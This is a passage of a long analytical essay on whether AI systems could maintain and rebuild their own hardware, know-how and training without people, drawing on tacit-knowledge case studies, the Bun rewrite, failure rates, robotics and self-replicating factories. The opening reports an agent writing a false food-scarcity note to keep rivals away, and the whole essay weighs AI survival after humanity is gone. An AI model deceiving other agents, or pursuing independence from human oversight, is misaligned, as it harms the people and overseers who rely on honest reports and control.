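Refusing to help attack people would protect no one if there were no people left. But Wang and colleagues also count factual accuracy as part of safety, and agents would still need accurate records. In *TerraLingua*, one agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and its reasoning shows that it wanted to keep other agents away so it could have the food. Such a note can remain after its author dies, and later agents would have to check the south themselves to discover that it was false.

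## Whether lost know-how can be rebuilt from records

Even an accurate record may leave out what its reader needs. An engineer can write down every setting of a machine but omit the habit that makes the settings work, because she has never noticed it. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for such know-how, which people use but have not written down. If people were gone, AI systems would still have their records but could not ask them about the gaps.

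### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. The words in brackets matter because even a complete library would lack knowledge that cannot be written down. Somebody could still write down the rest, or a later reader might work it out.

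The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists learn from one another. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person. The right-hand column of the table applies his list to machines that have only the records, which Collins himself does not do.

| Kind | Why the record lacks it | What might recover it without people |
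|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it | Private files, or experiment |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Varying details that seemed unimportant |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot replace pointing, showing or touching | Film, in part, or handling the material |
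| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it matters | Recordings of the expert at work, or better science |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Learning from many examples |

The last kind is the most disputed. Some people think science will eventually explain all such abilities, while others think that abilities like language exist only in societies. According to Taber's review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins locates an important part of tacit knowledge in society and believes this part separates people from machines.

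Language models are a problem for this view. They write grammatical sentences, although nobody gave them a full set of rules. They could learn this from text because a written sentence is an example of language in use, whereas a welding manual only describes welding. Machines may therefore be able to recover some knowledge that nobody can put into words, as long as the archive contains enough examples of people using it.

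### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although much had already been published. The laboratories learned from others that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff. Scientists twice tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one, and failed.

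One of the missing details was where to put a large capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen it on a metal frame close to the top electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show distances. Someone with only the diagram would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A*, and the longer wire would stop the laser from working.

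Other information was misleading. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British team found it impossible to make. Another British team filed the electrodes roughly from templates, and an American one used pieces of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that sharing the fact that rough shapes worked would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, at a time when the equipment for a whole laser cost £500 to £2,000.

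Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles never contain enough for anyone else to repeat the work, and competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. So the study doesn't show that the laser was impossible to describe, and Collins accepted that someone might reinvent it without help. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

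Physicists took much longer to learn how to reproduce a measurement of sapphire. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time after being struck. Physicists elsewhere wanted to use sapphire in gravitational-wave detectors but could not match the team's figures for Q, which measures how slowly the vibration fades. The Moscow team reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody in the West got above about 50 million.

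A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow team then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending one crystal, and later learned that the crystal was not as good as the Russian had thought. They finally measured a Q above 100 million in June 1999, during his next visit. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

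The visits also convinced the Glasgow team that the Russian result was real, so they kept trying after repeated failures. Another physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. AI systems with incomplete records would still have this advantage, because they would know that people had made computer chips.

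### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, an American nuclear warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed more when it began a programme to refurbish the warheads in 2000. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The production plant was gone except for a small pilot facility, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

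The agency planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, the agency found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. It completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule and about eight years after the programme began. The problems cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on Fogbank production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready.

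The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit shows terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. GAO does put most of the blame on management. The agency did less work at the pilot plant than it had planned, and it dropped the substitute in 2000 partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. But GAO also says the agency had lost knowledge of how to make the material. Better management would have given people more time, but they would still have had to relearn the process.

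Another way to recover from such a loss is to use a substitute. By 2007, better computer models had given the agency more confidence that a different material would work. AI systems that could not repeat an old process might likewise find a new one that did the same job.

### Moving chip production

Chip-making is hard to move even while the experts are alive, and AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found these experts' skills hard to copy. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Collier said that a shortage of people with the right training always comes up in discussions about bringing chip production back to the United States.

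Lee suggested that, in addition to having unwritten expertise, Taiwanese workers might be more willing to work night shifts, which would not matter to a machine. He said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. None of them estimated the cost or timing of moving a particular factory, so their remarks are weaker evidence than the laser and Fogbank cases.

### Whether a technology can be uninvented

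MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, draw on the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections. They argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old designers, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented, and developing them again would partly require reinvention rather than simply copying. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, later treated the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a much larger system of materials, skills and institutions.

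The writer Jonathan Schell held that nobody can erase nuclear knowledge from the world. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes an author named Ford, who replies that Schell may be right but that relearning can still be terribly hard after a long absence. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an experiment in which an American laboratory asked three physicists new to the field to try to design a bomb on paper from public information. A paper design shows that newcomers can recover ideas, but it doesn't test the practical skills needed to make anything.

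Both sides can be right if "uninvented" means slow and expensive to recover. A country can wait for a slow recovery, but AI systems might not be able to. If relearning chip-making took them eight years, as long as the Fogbank programme, they could run out of working processors before they finished unless they had spares.

### Restarting the chip factories

Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers is a case of uninvention across a whole industry. Lee thought people might need decades to restart the factories. In their exchange, Cotra gave two reasons to expect AI systems to do it sooner.

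The first is that companies will already have trained AI systems on the work. The know-how would then survive in the systems' weights, and nobody would have to rebuild it. Lee granted that some AI system might by then have all the information the others needed, but he questioned how much the systems would have. The training would also have to happen while there were still experts to learn from.

In imitation learning, a robot learns to reproduce recorded human actions. Like an apprentice, it could pick up useful habits that experts don't know they have or don't know matter. But the recording would have to include the right information. Video of a technician tightening a bolt shows the movement of her hand but not how hard she turns.

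Cotra's other answer is that AI systems may become so good at learning that they don't need such training. They would read the textbooks on an unfamiliar task, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

How long it would take AI systems to rebuild lost know-how depends heavily on what they can measure along the way. Suppose a process has 20 settings, each with five possible values, and works only if all 20 are right. If a measurement after each step shows whether that setting is right, 100 tries are enough. If only the finished product shows whether the process worked, there are about 95 trillion combinations to search.

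Incomplete records would greatly narrow the search. If the archive gives 17 of the 20 settings correctly and leaves the other three blank, only 125 combinations remain. But if it gives all 20 and three are wrong, there are about 73,000 possible corrections, because nobody knows which three to change. The laser builders had the second kind of problem when they put the capacitor on the bench without suspecting that its position mattered.

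These numbers are invented, and real engineers can usually tell when they are getting closer. But physical trials are slow. The Glasgow team tested about one suspension a day. AI systems with many sets of equipment could run trials in parallel, but they would need to build or maintain all that equipment while still learning how.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI would help novices acquire practical biological skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the other 76 had only the internet.

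The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% with AI help and 18.8% without it, so the trial had too few successes to detect any but a large effect. When they combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

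AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the people who used it succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't. The AI users also finished about six days sooner. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The internet-only group's 55.3% success rate at growing cells is evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. The work involves keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, and this group had none. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. This suggests that film can convey some of what text leaves out, and archived films could remain available after the people in them have died.

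The trial tests Cotra's prediction indirectly. The models could not physically handle anything, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image, so the models often had only a novice's description of what was happening. Hong and colleagues also point out that newer models designed for biology make fewer errors of this kind. But the participants had working hands and eyes and a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked, all of which AI systems restarting an industry might lack.

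### Moving a program to another language

AI systems have done far better at rebuilding software. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

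The work went through several stages:

1. **Guide.** Sumner spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down for other agents.
2. **Trial.** Agents translated three files and checked the results before starting on all 1,448.
3. **Translation.** As many as 64 agents worked at once. Two others reviewed each change, with instructions to look for mistakes.
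4. **Compiling.** None of the new code worked at first. Agents fixed about 1,600 errors found by the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. This took around 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
5. **Testing.** Agents corrected the program until it passed Bun's existing tests.

Sumner watched for problems throughout and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. Early on, for example, agents sharing files interfered with one another's work, so he had Claude forbid the commands that caused this.

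Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in the project's success. But outside evidence suggests the new version works. Willison (2026) found traces of it in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it seemed to be running on millions of devices.

Liu (2026) objected that tests cover only known behaviour in known situations and may miss faults that appear under unusual conditions. Agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it, so no person had read all of it. Without people, this would eventually be true of every large program.

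### How much the tests explain

Bun's tests make about a million checks. They are written in a different language from the program, so they worked just as well on the Rust version. They let the agents find out whether each part of the program behaved correctly without asking Sumner. Without them, someone would have had to find the mistakes by using the program.

But the port and the laboratory trial differed in several other ways.

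| | Laboratory trial | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| What the records contained | General information, much of it in text and video | The complete working program |
| Who did the work | Novices, some with AI advice | AI agents |
| Supervision | None on technique | The program's creator |
| Feedback | Often after days of work | Usually quick and automatic |
| AI models | Mid-2025 | An early version of a 2026 model |

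The DNA task in the trial suggests that a reliable test is not enough, because a test can show that something is wrong without showing what to change. Participants could send in samples every day and get the exact DNA sequence back within 24 hours, but few succeeded, and those with AI help were no more likely to finish. The Fogbank team also knew that its final batches were faulty but could not correct them in time.

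The Bun agents could consult the original code whenever a test failed, so the port translated knowledge that nobody had lost. A closer parallel to Lee's thought experiment would be to delete the code, keep the manuals and tests, and have agents rebuild the program. They might well succeed, because they could try many versions quickly, but the port does not show that they would.

A chip factory could keep more of its know-how if it recorded its workers' actions, the machine settings and the measurements after each step. Cotra thinks it is important that researchers have begun training robots through imitation and practice. A direct test of her argument would be to shut down a production line, bar its former workers from helping, and see how long AI systems with robots and these records take to restart it.

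## Whether machines can maintain and replace their own hardware

If AI systems took years to restart a chip factory, their existing machines would have to last until it was running. The files that hold their knowledge would be the easiest thing to protect.

### Keeping files readable

A hard disk in constant use usually lasts several years. A worn flash drive can start losing data after a year or so without power, while magnetic tape keeps it for around 30 years in a cool, dry room. Tests that speed up ageing suggest that data written into glass might last for thousands of years. But tape and glass need a working reader, which may wear out long before the data degrades.

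Storage systems guard against decay by keeping several copies of each file along with a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from the file's contents. If even one bit of a copy changes, the program will almost certainly calculate a different number. It can then overwrite the damaged copy with one that still matches the checksum.

Suppose an archive keeps three copies on separate drives, and each drive independently has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If nothing replaces the failed drives, the chance that all three will have failed within a century is about 98%. If a machine replaces failed drives at the end of each year and copies the files onto the new ones, the chance of losing everything in a century falls to about 1.2%, and the archive uses about 15 new drives in that time. The copies should be kept far apart so that a single fire or flood can't destroy all three. The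 archive can then last many times longer than any of its drives, provided there is a supply of working replacements.

### How fast the processors would run out

Processors are harder to do without, because an AI system needs a great many of them to work. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software can restart such a job from a saved copy on other processors, but it cannot repair a broken processor.

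That comes to about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 processors. Not all of them meant a dead processor, since software and network faults also stop a job. If about half had each destroyed a processor, the annual loss would be about 9%. This is an assumption for the sake of a calculation, and the true rate for newer hardware may be higher or lower. Without replacements, the share still working after t years would be:

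share working = 0.91ᵗ

About 62% of the processors would still work after five years and 39% after ten. AI Impacts puts a processor's lifetime at five to seven years, and if processors wear out at that age, the later losses would be much faster. Power or cooling would probably fail sooner than the processors would under either estimate, stopping them all at once.

Some of the surviving processors may also be stuck in servers that no longer run. Suppose each server holds eight processors and needs all eight to run. After five years at the same failure rate, 62% of the processors would still work, but only about 2% of the servers would have all eight working. A robot that could move processors between servers would make most of the surviving ones usable again. Software that could run a server with some of its processors missing would also help.

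Swapping parts between machines delays the decline but does not stop it. At this failure rate, keeping 100,000 processors running would require 9,000 new ones a year, along with replacement pumps, fans, cables and power supplies.

### The work people do on site

Monitoring software can often identify the failed part in a data centre, but a person then has to find the right rack, pull out the part without disturbing the cables around it, and fit a new one. People also clean filters, mend leaks in the cooling system and service the standby generators. On a power grid, crews clear fallen trees, replace transformers and repair lines after storms. In a chip factory, as Lee suspected, much of the work left for people is repairing the machines that do the rest.

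Hiroshi Yamakawa's checklist adds less obvious jobs, such as predicting when hardware will fail and protecting it from weather and animals. Yamakawa concluded that AI systems might need more than a century to become completely self-sustaining with current technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. The estimate relies on chatbots' ratings, which are a weak basis for a forecast.

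Machines already do some of the inspection. Demand for four-legged robots comes from inspection, security and surveillance, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Robot arms are common in electronics and car factories. But finding an overheated cable is only the first part of the job, and the repair may involve reaching behind a cabinet and loosening a corroded bolt.

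Two examples from decades ago show that a factory can cut most of its staff and still depend on people. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a computer-controlled system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it for each 12-hour shift, doing work that would otherwise have taken about 30 operators. The Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was planning an "unmanned" factory where robots would make other robots. It expected to employ 100 supervisory staff in the first year and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce at an ordinary factory with the same output.

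### The argument from touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made the most detailed case against an early end to that dependence. In September 2025, he argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that current training methods would not give humanoid robots skilled hands. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune the following February that investors were still putting billions of dollars into such robots.

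Companies such as Tesla and Figure train robots largely on video of people using their hands. They hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from huge collections of data beat hand-written rules. Brooks replies that each of those successes depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Engineers had long recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and text, but they have no such tradition for touch.

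Human touch is also very detailed, and video does not capture it directly. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Other nerve endings detect stretching, vibration and the slight slip of an object about to fall, and muscles and tendons sense force.

Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped a match, failed to pick it up from the table and fumbled with the next one. She took four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand.

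In some training methods, a person operates the robot remotely. A typical project records the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times and trains a neural network to imitate it. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, estimated from videos that this gave a precision of about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to fold towels. The operators can feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so they cannot demonstrate skills that depend on touch.

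Most robot hands are much simpler than human hands. The most common type is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, and many warehouse robots use suction cups. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, but others can check his account of the hardware independently.

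Brooks also doubts that researchers are training robots to learn the right thing. Most methods train a robot to choose its next movement based on its current sensor readings. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, for example by changing their grip on a screwdriver as the screw tightens.

### Doing the work without human hands

Damon Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that better control matters more than better hands. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have performed surgery with them. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Binder reasons that if people can do skilled work with such crude equipment, a sufficiently capable AI system could too.

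These examples are good evidence that a hand as sensitive as a person's is not always necessary. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar repairs, because remote operators usually have equipment designed for the task, and an amputee can still feel forces through the rest of the arm. In the match experiment, losing touch in her fingertips made the woman much slower, but she still lit the match. An AI population might accept slow work if it had enough robots, except where a delay or a dropped part would cause more damage.

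Engineers could also change the work to suit the machine. Binder suggests fixing tools directly to robot arms instead of making robots grip handles designed for fingers. A data centre could similarly use servers that slide out on rails and cables that connect themselves. Brooks's argument is weaker against specialised machines in a building designed for them than against a humanoid that can step into any human job. But existing mines, power lines and factories are designed for human hands, and without people, AI systems would have to rebuild them while keeping them running.

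Software has sometimes made up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière mention high-precision tasks that the company Physical Intelligence performed with basic grippers, and Binder notes that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Folding laundry and assembling boxes are not much like replacing a bearing in a turbine. A fair test would give robots a variety of repairs they had not practised and count how often they finished the job and how often they broke something.

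### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly production was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double | Typical use or source of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection and security |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
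| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Includes military use |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

The humanoid figure is growing fastest but is the weakest indicator of useful work, because most humanoid robots cannot yet do much of it. Denain and Rivière also warn that production can double quickly for a while from such a small base without establishing a trend.

If humanoids did become useful, precision reducers would probably be the first parts to run short. These gears sit between a fast, weak motor and a joint, and turn the motor's speed into force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Highly dexterous hands could raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. Manufacturers can expand production, since reducers are much easier to make than chips.

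Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if demand for humanoids suddenly soared at the end of 2027. They thought production of 1.5 to 3 million a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Because the estimate assumes that people do this work throughout, it describes how a robot workforce might begin but doesn't show whether it could replace itself.

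How long each robot lasts matters as much as how many the factories make. At a steady 500,000 a year, factories could sustain 2.5 million robots if each hypothetically lasted five years, but only 250,000 if each lasted six months. A record of how often working humanoids break down and what repairs cost would be more informative than another production figure. Without that record, Timothy Lee's worry about a motor that fails every week is a guess.

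### Von Neumann's machine

Robots that maintained a power plant would eventually need replacing themselves. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to make another like itself. *From Idea to Reality* describes his design, which has three units and an information tape:

1. **Build.** A building unit reads a description of any machine from the tape and makes that machine.
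2. **Copy.** A copying unit makes a second copy of the tape.
3. **Control.** A control unit tells the other two when to act.

If the tape describes all three units, the building unit makes a new set, the copying unit makes a new tape, and the control unit combines them into a second complete machine.

The machine follows its tape as instructions and also copies it without interpreting it. The tape therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. Copying the tape also allows improvement, because a change to it passes to every later machine. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that von Neumann wanted to know how machines could evolve. He did not regard mere self-copying as remarkable, since crystals do it without becoming more complex.

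Current AI systems have the copying unit but not the building unit. Copying software to another computer does not reproduce the computer.

Von Neumann imagined his machine in a "sea" of spare parts, as Freitas and Zachary put it. It would pick up one part after another, keep the ones on its list and throw the rest back. He recognised that the choice of parts could make the problem too easy or too hard. If the sea contained complete robot arms and computers, the machine would only have to bolt them together. Most of the work would then be making those parts, but his design starts with parts that are already made.

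### A factory on the Moon

In 1980, NASA examined what it would take to make the parts as well. A year earlier, a NASA working group had calculated that a 100-ton factory on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the factory first made more factories, the job would take less than 20 years, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

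The organisers of the 1980 study avoided the controversial subject of full self-replication until NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, visited in the third week and insisted on it. Four participants then formed a separate team, which planned to develop the system in stages. Robots would first assemble copies from ready-made sections, then from smaller components such as motors and chips. Later they would make those components from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the study's report, predicted that the last stage would be the hardest.

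The proposed factory would have started as a 100-tonne "seed". Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate it into useful materials. Other machines would make parts, and about 4 tonnes of mobile robots would assemble and repair everything under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tonnes of new machinery a year. If each seed then built one copy of itself a year, the number of seeds N after T years would follow this rule:

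T = 1 + log₂ N

There would be 512 seeds after ten years. The designers estimated that fully describing the seed would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes. That now fits easily on a memory card, so storing the instructions would be the simple part. They called their other figures crude estimates and offered the design as a proof of principle. Frosch left when the presidency changed in 1981, and his successors did not fund the project.

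### Closure

The lunar designers also had to ask whether the factory could make everything it was made of. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control information that it can supply. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets the requirement at nearly 100% closure, including the tools that make the parts.

The list of parts can grow quickly, because each new machine contains parts that may need further machines. Freitas and Zachary showed that everything depends on how many new kinds of part each kind adds on average. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each adds r more. The final number is:

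total kinds = 1,000 / (1 − r)

The list stops at 2,000 if r is 0.5 and at 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends, so the factory can never be complete. Freitas and Zachary point out that the industrial economy as a whole must be closed, since existing machines, operated by people, make all the other machines. But nobody knew how small a machine economy could be and still support itself.

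A factory must also get enough of each material, quickly enough. For a given element, Freitas and Zachary calculate how much rock the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the rock, and E is the fraction the factory extracts. Suppose copper makes up 2% of the machinery and 0.5% of the rock, and the factory extracts 80% of it. R is then 5, so each kilogram of machinery takes 5 kg of rock. If the factory can process only 4 kg of rock per kilogram of machinery but has enough of everything else, it gets four-fifths of the copper it needs. Its closure is then 99.6% by mass, but it cannot wire all its motors.

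Earlier studies estimated that factories in space could reach 90 to 96% closure. Those factories were not meant to copy themselves, so the figure is not an estimate for the lunar design. Freitas and Zachary call the items a factory cannot make "vitamin parts" because, like vitamins in the body, they may be needed only in small amounts. Their examples include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

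The amount of new plant that a stock of such parts can support is:

new plant = imported parts / (1 − closure)

For a stock of 40 tonnes, this gives:

| Closure by mass | New plant that 40 tonnes of parts can support |
|---|---|
| 90% | 400 tonnes |
| 96% | 1,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 4,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 40,000 tonnes |

At 96%, growth stops at 1,000 tonnes of new plant. The plant would then start to shrink, because its imported parts wear out. If a tenth of them fail each year, it needs 4 tonnes of replacements a year to stay the same size. A more cautious system would build 500 tonnes and keep 20 tonnes of imported parts as spares, which would last ten years.

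Chips would probably be among the parts an AI population couldn't make for itself. They weigh little, so a factory could make most of its own parts by mass and still be unable to make the chips that control it. Their low weight would also make a large stock easy to store, and that stock could last many years. Freitas and Zachary also mention designing the whole system around simpler components. Simpler chips might be easier to make, but an AI system would need more of them and more electricity to do the same work.

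A system can start well below full closure if it gets help. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, proposed landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and each generation of machines would make a larger share of the next until the industry needed nothing from Earth. An AI population on Earth would have air, water, scrap metal and existing factories, none of which are readily available on the Moon. It could also begin the process while people still supplied what it lacked. If people disappeared before the process was complete, the time it had to finish would depend on how much it had in stock.

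### How fast automated industry could grow

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that once machines can supply all the missing labour, they will build more machines at an accelerating rate, which they call an "industrial explosion". In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set. At that rate, one tonne of machinery would become about 4.5 million billion tonnes in a year, so the growth could not last long.

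Binder's estimate assumes no new technology. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity and ore it uses. Von Neumann had also found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In the calculation, Binder replaced human workers with robots and computer chips and found that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

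The main reason is that such an economy could put far more of its output into growth. People now consume about four-fifths of what the American economy makes, and extra factories would be useless without workers to run them. If factories could also make the workers, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces workers paid $30 an hour. Working day and night, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. But this calculation leaves no time for repairs, and a robot that spent half its time being repaired would take at least twice as long.

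Wear also affects how quickly the whole economy grows:

growth rate = (new machinery − worn-out machinery) / existing machinery

Suppose 100 tonnes of machinery can make 80 tonnes more in a year. If 10 tonnes wear out in that time, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 1.3 years. If 50 tonnes wear out, it grows by 30% and doubles in about 2.6 years. If 80 tonnes wear out, all the new machinery is used for replacements and the stock doesn't grow. Binder's tables include the wear on existing equipment, but they date from 2017 and have no data on how a general-purpose robot workforce would wear out.

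Today's economy also has too few automated factories to grow at the full rate from the start. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is faster than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière thought plausible three years after a surge in demand. The estimates differ partly because Binder counts many kinds of robot and because Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots building robots.

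History offers some evidence that production can grow quickly when governments treat it as urgent. During the Second World War, American output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year, although it took four years to build the industry from almost nothing. That was easier than making every product without human workers, because the product was already known and the country had plenty of workers.

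### What could slow it down

Natural resources are one possible limit. Binder thinks cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but that other sources could replace it. An economy that burned no fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would not slow growth much. This argument works better for materials that become expensive than for those that become unavailable, since a factory cannot use extra steel in place of a chemical it has run out of.

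The tables may also hide gaps in closure. They show that the economy as a whole can make chips, but with only 402 industries, they can't list every lens, gas and machine tool that chip-making requires. A shortage of one of these could stop a factory without appearing in the calculation.

Binder also answers objections about slow adoption and regulation, arguing that they would delay the growth but probably not prevent it, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than the rest. Neither would matter once people were gone, though both affect how much automated industry would exist by then.

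Binder also argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects that engineers would have automated that task too by then. Without people, there would be no workers to move, so machines that could do 19 of the 20 tasks could keep the economy going only until their stock of whatever the twentieth supplied ran out.

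## Whether AI can do the research that renews it

AI research may be one of the tasks that machines cannot yet finish alone. If so, an AI population could keep its power plants running for decades while still relying on models that people had trained.

Those models would slowly go out of date. Ten years after people trained the last one, it might be running on simpler chips, in buildings that robots had altered for their own use, with spare parts that no manual described. It could look up some of these changes, but it would have more trouble with new skills, such as repairing a kind of machine that did not exist during its training. It would also keep every weakness it started with.

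### Notes and weights

A system already in use can continue learning by keeping notes or by changing its weights. Notes are easy to change, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose an agent writes 20 notes a day of 200 tokens each and can read a million tokens at once. Its notes will fill that space in 250 days, after which something has to choose which ones to shorten or leave out.

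Notes also seem to convey facts better than skill. Epoch AI researchers gave leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a scratchpad for recording what they learned from a complex board game. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the models had not improved even after 30 attempts. A note can record that an attack failed, but it may not convey the judgement needed to tell when a similar attack would work.

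Training can build that judgement into the weights, but the same weights also store the rest of the model's knowledge. Training a model on a new type of pump may therefore damage its knowledge of turbines, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Something similar may have happened when further training on Moltbook posts roughly halved a model's score for truthfulness. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material into each round of training, which is another reason to preserve the archive.

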